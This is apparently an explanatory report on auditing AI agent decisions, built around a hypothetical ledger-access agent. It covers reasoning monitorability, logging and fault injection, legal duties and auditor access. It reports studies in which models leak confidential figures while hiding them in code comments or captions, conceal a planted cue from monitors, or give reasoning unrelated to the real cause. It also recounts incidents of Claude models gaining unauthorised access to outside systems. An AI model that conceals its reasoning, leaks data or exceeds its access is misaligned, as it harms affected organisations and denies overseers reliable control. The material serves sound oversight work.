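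Deciding whether Santos may open a ledger is probably easy for a current model, and the range of easy tasks is growing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated the difficulty of maths problems that models could solve without any written reasoning. Expressed as a length of time, the difficulty was 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.9 minutes for GPT-6 Astra. The institute warned that the second figure may be too high if the model had seen some of the problems in training.

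Emmons and colleagues measure two properties of a model's reasoning that are easier to assess than faithfulness. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether it contains every step needed to reach the answer. Five models scored between 95% and nearly 100% on both, but the scores cover only difficult problems that the models had solved correctly. A high coverage score doesn't show that the reasoning is faithful, and Emmons and colleagues don't claim that it does. An argument that fully supports a refusal would get a top score even if the agent had refused for another reason.

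### Reading reasoning and reading actions

For monitoring, the reasoning only has to help an evaluator detect things that actions and answers don't reveal, so it needn't be a perfect account of the model's computation. OpenAI measured this with tests that Guan and colleagues developed in 2025. One model performed a task, and a second model, the monitor, answered a question about what the first had done. Depending on the test, the question was whether a planted hint had influenced the first model's answer, which steps that model had taken, or whether it had cheated on a coding task. The monitor saw only the reasoning, only the actions and final outputs, or both.

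OpenAI scored the monitors by multiplying the share of positive cases they caught by the share of negative cases they correctly passed. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that guesses by coin toss scores 0.25. Monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors limited to actions and outputs, as Guan and colleagues had also found. The monitors that could read the reasoning generally did better when it was longer.

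The size of this benefit depends on the model. Monitors could learn less from Astra's reasoning than from that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because Astra's was shorter and sometimes empty. On two of the tests, the gap remained even when OpenAI compared reasoning of the same length. In one of these, a set of health questions, the planted cue shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a rationale that looked unrelated to the cue. Yet on the same test, Astra's final answers mentioned using the cue more often than its predecessor's did, so evaluators should read both the reasoning and the final answers. In its *Safety overview* (2026) of the model, OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond examining the reasoning.

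A model can get a higher monitoring score without being more open. In one test, Astra and its predecessor leaked the same confidential figures. Astra was easier to catch from its actions because it usually hid the figures in conspicuous code comments, while its predecessor used subtler places such as image captions.

Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, use a score that allows for answers the model would have got right without the cue. If p₀ is the success rate without the cue and p₁ the rate with it, then at least a share

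(p₁ − p₀)/p₁

of the successes with the cue are due to it. The score is the share of these successes that the monitor attributes to the cue, divided by this minimum and capped at 1. Suppose a model succeeds 40% of the time without a cue and 80% of the time with it. At least half of its successes depend on the cue, so a monitor that detects reliance on the cue in 30% of them scores 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. This avoids Young's problem with chance, but it doesn't penalise false alarms. A monitor that flagged every success would score 1.

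Wang and colleagues tested small looped models, which pass each token through the same layers several times and so can do more computation without writing it down. When they told one model to conceal the cue, its score on logic problems fell from 77.9% with four passes to 41.8% with eight. On five of the eight tasks, extra passes made little difference to what the reasoning revealed, and looped models weren't clearly harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth.

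Written reasoning is therefore evidence of what caused a decision, but not proof, and is most useful for choosing what to test. If the access agent's reasoning mentions last week's refusal, the company can delete that entry from the model input, keep everything else the same and rerun the decision several times. If Santos now gets access more often, the entry affected the decision, even if the reply gave a different reason. The company should run this test even if the reasoning doesn't mention the refusal, because the models in Young's experiment didn't acknowledge a supposed earlier answer in almost two thirds of the cases where they had switched to it.

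## Obtaining and validating records of steps and inputs

The company can rerun a decision with an entry deleted from the model input only if it saved that input, because it usually can't reconstruct the input later. By the time Maria Santos complains, her profile, the access policy, or the model may have changed.

### What to record

The fields worth keeping depend on which questions the final outputs leave open.

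| Open question | Minimum record |
|---|---|
| Why did the mix of decisions change? | Type of request; output of each step; versions of the model, instructions and policy |
| Why do two surfaces disagree? | Surface; full model input at each step; versions |
| Did a tool return old or partial data? | Arguments, full result and status of each call; date of the data; response time |
| Did the agent follow the procedure? | Name and order of the steps; each tool call with its arguments and result |
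| Where did an error start? | Original request; full input and output of each step; any confidence scores |
| Did the stated reason produce the decision? | Full model input, in a form the company can edit and rerun; model version and settings; the reply |

The company should save the exact text of the model input. A link to the access policy isn't enough, because someone may later edit the linked page. Chen and colleagues point out that without the prompt and the message history, a log shows the order of events but not what information each component had when it acted.

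Their benchmark, TraceElephant, has a simple format that a company could copy, with one set of fields for the whole run and another for each step. The access company might record the second step of Santos's run like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Run | 20417 |
| Task | "I need to open the payments ledger", with Santos's name, firm and email address |
| Step and component | 2, profile fetch |
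| Input | Client record 3108 |
| Tool and arguments | get_profile, client 3108 |
| Tool result | Role: accounts clerk. Contract: active. Last 30 days: 41 logins, 3 failed |
| Tool status | Success |
| Output | The profile above |
| Surface | Web page |
| Date of the data | 3 October 2026 |
| Start time and duration | 3 November 2026, 10:14:07; 1.9 seconds |
| Versions | Profile service 5.2; agent build 118 |

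The last four rows extend TraceElephant's published fields. Without them, this record would look normal, because the call succeeded and the profile is complete. The date shows that the service returned a month-old copy.

The record of the third step should contain the profile again, as part of the input to the risk-scoring model, because data can get lost or cut short between steps.

### Where to capture the records

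Chen and colleagues recorded their runs without changing the agents' code. They sent every model request through a proxy, a program that saved the request and its settings, forwarded it to the model, and saved the response. The proxy can also edit requests, which is useful for testing explanations.

A proxy of this kind records tool use only when it appears in the text sent to or from the model. In the access agent, ordinary code may fetch the profile and apply the rules. If the profile service timed out twice before returning the profile, the proxy would record the profile sent to the risk-scoring model but not the timeouts. Records from other places can fill such gaps.

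| Capture point | What it records | What it misses | Can a customer use it without the vendor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent | Any step, including ordinary code | Steps the developers forgot to instrument | No |
| Between agent and model | Exact model inputs, outputs and settings | Steps without a model call | Only if customers can choose where the agent sends its model requests |
| Between agent and tools | Arguments, results, status and timing | What the agent did with the result | Yes, for tools the customer runs |
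| In the systems the agent changes | Actual changes, and often who read what | Reasons, and faults that leave these systems unchanged | Yes, for the customer's own systems |

Suppose the access company had bought the agent from a vendor but still ran its own web page, profile service and ledger. It could detect that the agent had picked the wrong Maria Santos without the vendor's help. The web page's log contains the email address the client gave, and the profile service's log contains the number of the client record the agent requested. If that record has a different email address, the agent picked the wrong client.

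The two logs are hard to match. At ten thousand decisions an hour, nearly three requests arrive every second. If the agent can take up to two seconds to ask for a profile, each fetch could belong to any of five or six requests. Recording the same run number in both logs would solve this, but the vendor would have to make the agent pass it on. Even without a run number, the company can flag any fetched profile whose email address matches none of the recent requests.

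Santos's employer runs none of these systems, so it can record only its own requests and the replies.

### OpenTelemetry's conventions

OpenTelemetry is an open-source standard for recording what software does. Its basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation, and the spans from one run form a trace. If every product uses the same field names, a company can change its monitoring software without rewriting its instrumentation.

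OpenTelemetry's naming conventions for AI agents aren't final yet. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a span for each model call, and a companion document, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, covers agents. Both had the status "Development" in April 2026, and TrueFoundry, which sells AI infrastructure, still described the conventions as in development in August. By then they covered planning, tool execution, and calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting models to tools.

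OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* define an event that can hold the chat history and the model's settings, but instrumentation that follows the conventions doesn't record message content unless developers turn it on. A company that keeps the defaults may therefore learn how long the risk-scoring call took and how many tokens it used, but not which profile the model read. If the company turns the event on, it can store the text separately from the traces so that engineers can look at timings without seeing anyone's personal data.

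OpenTelemetry also tells developers of existing instrumentation not to switch to newer conventions by default, so two parts of one agent may use different names for the same field. The easiest way to find out what an installation records is to send one request and read the resulting record. The company will probably have to add its own field for the profile's date, since that field is specific to its service.

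### Reasoning that providers withhold

A proxy can't record reasoning that the model provider doesn't send. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users a summary instead of the full reasoning. It cited user experience and competitive advantage, and it also wanted to be able to monitor reasoning that hadn't been trained to look acceptable to users. Anthropic also summarised long reasoning from its Claude 4 models, released in May 2025, and invited customers who needed the full text to contact its sales team.

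Part of the competitive concern is distillation, or training one model on another's outputs. A competitor can learn much more from written reasoning than from a one-word decision.

Some APIs return the reasoning encrypted so that the company can send it back with the next request. The company's record of the model input is then complete but partly unreadable. The company should still keep the encrypted text because it may need it to rerun the step. It should also label any summaries of the reasoning as summaries, because they may leave out the sentence that mentions last week's refusal.

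### Validating the records

Records can have gaps that nobody notices until an investigation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic found three by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that the search missed and that Anthropic discovered only while assembling records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

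In all four cases, Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. A description of how a system should work is therefore poor evidence of what happened in a run.

The access company can check for missing records by comparing the number of records with a count from another source. If it handles 500 requests a day, with five steps each, it should have 2,500 step records per day. The model provider's bill gives an independent count of the model calls.

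#### Injecting known faults

To check that the records contain the right fields, the company can cause a fault on purpose and look for it.

| Injected fault | What the records should show |
|---|---|
| The profile service returns last month's copy | An old date next to the status "success" |
| The first step picks the other Maria Santos | A client record whose email address differs from the one in the request |
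| The agent skips the contract check | No call to the contract service |
| The risk-scoring model never receives the policy | No policy text in the model input |
| The profile service responds slowly | A longer duration and, if the agent uses its fallback, a different model version |

The company needs to compare each faulty run with a clean run of the same request. If the two records differ only in run number and time, they don't capture the fault, and the company has to add a field that does. If the agent's behaviour varies by chance, the company needs several runs of each kind.

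Researchers also have to check that a planted fault took effect. Zhang and colleagues, who broke components of a food-ordering agent, had their test program confirm each change and discard any that had no effect. Boston and colleagues used separate programs to confirm that each planted error was in the expected field and that the clean documents had none. Without such a check, an unchanged record could mean either that the instrumentation missed the fault or that there was no fault to record.

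#### Resetting the agent between tests

Zhang and colleagues first ran all their tests on one copy of the agent without restarting it. An order placed in one round remained in the next and made tests of the order list fail. These failures appeared whichever component the researchers broke, so they looked like a real dependency between components. The researchers noticed the mistake only when they tested the unbroken agent twice and got different results. They fixed it by starting a fresh copy for each round.

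The access agent could have the opposite problem if a clean run leaves Santos's current profile in a cache. The agent may use that cached profile in the next run, so an injected outage of the profile service would seem to have no effect.

Instrumentation can also change the agent's behaviour. In Pandey's pipeline with the strict time limit, a proxy that added 20 milliseconds could trigger the fallback more often. The company should compare decisions and response times with the instrumentation on and off.

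#### Reporting what the tests leave out

Zhang and colleagues' suite had 19 groups with tests and listed four more as "uncovered", including the groups for choosing tools and for memory. Its rules treated the loss of a group's last test as a failure. One of the 19 groups had only a single test, so its perfect pass rate meant very little.

The company can keep a similar list of fault types and capture points, marking each combination nobody has tried as "untested". The list should also give the number of trials for the others, because even if the records reveal a stale profile in 20 out of 20 trials, they could still miss up to 14% of such cases.

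A profile's date should come from the profile service's response, not from what the agent reports, and the agent shouldn't be able to edit or delete the log.

### Cost, sampling and privacy

Full model inputs can take up a lot of space because each one often repeats everything that came before. If every step adds one unit of text and the model rereads all of it, the inputs for N steps take up

1 + 2 + … + N = N(N + 1)/2

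units. This is 15 units for five steps but 435 for 29, roughly the average number of model calls per run in Chen and colleagues' records of Magentic-One. Storing each piece of text once, with a list of the pieces that made up each input, reduces the 435 units to 29.

Running an agent from start to finish also takes time. In Zhang and colleagues' system, the median conversation lasted 73 seconds, about 30 times as long as the entire suite of component tests. A company could run the component tests after every change and reserve full runs with injected faults for new releases.

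Keeping only a random sample of records saves space but can miss rare faults. If one in 1,000 runs has a fault, a 1% sample of 500 requests a day would contain a faulty run about once every 200 days. A better plan is to keep small fields, such as status and duration, for every run and decide whether to keep the full text when the run ends. The company could keep the text of every run with a slow tool or a mismatched email address, and a random sample of the rest. It needs the random sample because the other rules find only the faults that someone anticipated.

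Reading the records can cost more than storing them. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) to Claude for review. The search found no other cases of similar or greater severity, but it would have missed any case with none of those signs because Claude would not have reviewed it.

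Detailed records also contain personal data. Chen and colleagues largely avoided this problem by using public test tasks and a browser without personal profiles. They automatically removed file paths and possible personal identifiers, then inspected every trace by hand before release. They suggest replacing sensitive fields with hashes, which are codes computed from the original text.

The access company can't avoid recording real users' data, but it can hash their email addresses. The same address always produces the same code, so the company can still check whether the request and the profile match. The hash should use a secret key, since otherwise anyone with a list of addresses could compute their codes and identify the users. Hashed text can't be used to rerun a decision, so the company could also keep the original for a limited time, long enough for someone like Santos to complain,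 and let only a few people read it.

### Legal duties

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (Article 12). Providers and the organisations that use these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26). For most of these systems, the Act doesn't list the fields a log must contain, so a log could meet these rules without including the model inputs.

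Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on certain high-risk systems has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. An organisation would often need the records described above to explain these accurately.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, most of these rules were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems. For uses such as hiring and credit scoring, they would apply from 2 December 2027 at the latest. Companies should check the amended text for the date now in force. An agent that controls access to a payments ledger probably isn't high-risk under the Act, but one that decides on loans to individuals probably is.

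In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7. They told banks to validate models bought from vendors as well as their own, and to keep checking vendor models against the banks' own outcomes. If a vendor withheld the code, a bank might have to rely more on comparisons with other models and on sensitivity analysis, which means changing inputs and observing the results. The guidance predates language-model agents, so a bank should also consult the regulators' newer guidance.

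### How much access outside auditors need

An outside auditor usually has to negotiate for any access beyond what customers get. Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone are not enough for a rigorous audit. A system has too many possible inputs to test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. They also can't test the system's parts separately, for example to learn whether a model refuses harmful requests itself or depends on a filter. A developer who knows the test questions can also fix those answers without fixing the underlying fault.

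Casper and colleagues recommend white-box access and what they call outside-the-box access, which includes documentation, source code, training data and the results of internal tests. To protect trade secrets, developers could let auditors analyze a model without being able to copy it.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat query access as the minimum for a meaningful audit. They compare it with access to the training data, the training procedure or the untrained model's design, each of which could lead to many different models. Only the finished model therefore provides direct evidence of how a particular system behaves. Queries also reveal little about how the system works inside, and auditors can use them to test how it handles situations that haven't occurred yet. The same test can work on many systems, as a crash test does on many cars.

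Chatbots and their APIs can give different answers to the same prompt, and a provider may be able to recognise an auditor's requests. Cen and Alur therefore go too far in describing the results of such audits as "guaranteed to be faithful" to the system's behaviour in practice.

The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Cen and Alur accept that queries can't reveal a developer's intentions or working practices, and that many audits need more than queries. In one of their examples, Facebook gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes when it ranked posts around 2017. This amplified emotional content, and the company didn't detect the problem until 2019. An earlier audit of the training procedure might have led Facebook to reconsider the weighting.

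The two proposals differ mainly in what determines further access. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test, so the hypothesis determines what other evidence the auditor needs. This is efficient and resembles the procedure of naming a failure and finding the least access that reveals it, but it works only for failures the auditor has thought of. Casper and colleagues would give auditors more access whenever an audit calls for closer scrutiny, which gives auditors a better chance of finding failures they did not expect.

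Neither paper lists the records of an agent's runs as a type of access. For the access agent, these records would probably be more useful to an auditor than the model's weights.

#### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Recent outside reviews of AI companies have relied heavily on internal documents. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its own risk report. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI later took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside the companies, which METR published as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

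In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR published their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities. They considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, a conclusion they could not have reached by querying the models.

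According to Akinai Kanehiro (2026) in the Japanese outlet *Nihon Jiji Shimbun*, Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk team has. Anthropic would not be able to veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis.

Anthropic could still redact confidential information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it on the grounds that the details could help other AI developers. METR could disclose that the redactions mattered to its findings, and it described in general terms what was missing. In a companion review, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.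 METR had seen much more than before, but readers couldn't check most of the key evidence.

Access also doesn't make an auditor independent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and close social ties to Anthropic, and that the company can revoke any authority it grants. METR discloses that some of its staff have such ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges wrote in September, before the new arrangement began, but the objection about revocable authority would apply to any voluntary agreement. Still, Anthropic found the transcripts of the fourth security incident because it was preparing records for METR, so even a voluntary review can expose gaps.

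### What activations can add

White-box access could reveal some mistakes before the agent acts. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) trained probes to predict whether each step required a tool from the model's activations just before that step. They used two open models, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B, and labelled each step according to the correct next action in a public dataset of agent runs.

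The probes were right on 75% of new steps for GPT-OSS and 71% for Gemma. When GPT-OSS replayed 760 test runs, it failed to call a tool on 34% of the steps that required one. The probe flagged 258 of these 343 missed calls (75%).

The probe would also raise many false alarms. The published rates imply that the model rightly made no call on about 865 steps in the replay. In the main test, the probe wrongly predicted a tool call on 23% of the steps that didn't need one. At that rate, it would raise about 200 false alarms in the replay alongside the 258 correct flags, so only about 56% of its flags would be right.

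A separate probe predicted whether the next tool call was low, medium or high risk. For GPT-OSS, it was 90% accurate, but always predicting "low" would have been 89% accurate because 89% of the calls were low-risk. The probe did identify 49 of the 69 high-risk calls, all of which would have been missed by always predicting "low".

Tatsat and Shater first used a sparse autoencoder to convert the activations into features that people can inspect. Probes on the raw activations were more accurate on the same dataset but gave less indication of what had triggered a warning. Even the inspectable features don't prove why the model acted as it did. Removing some of them changed the probe's prediction, but the researchers didn't test whether it would also change the model's choice of action.

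A simple rule applied to the access agent's tool log can detect a skipped contract check, because the procedure always requires one. A probe would be more useful for an agent that decides when to look something up, especially if a missed lookup could lead to an action that is hard to undo. To use a probe, the company would need access to the model's activations, which rules out most models rented through an API.

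Even then, activations can't replace records of the tools. If last month's profile reaches the model without a date, it produces the same activations as a current profile with the same contents, so no probe can detect that the older profile is out of date.
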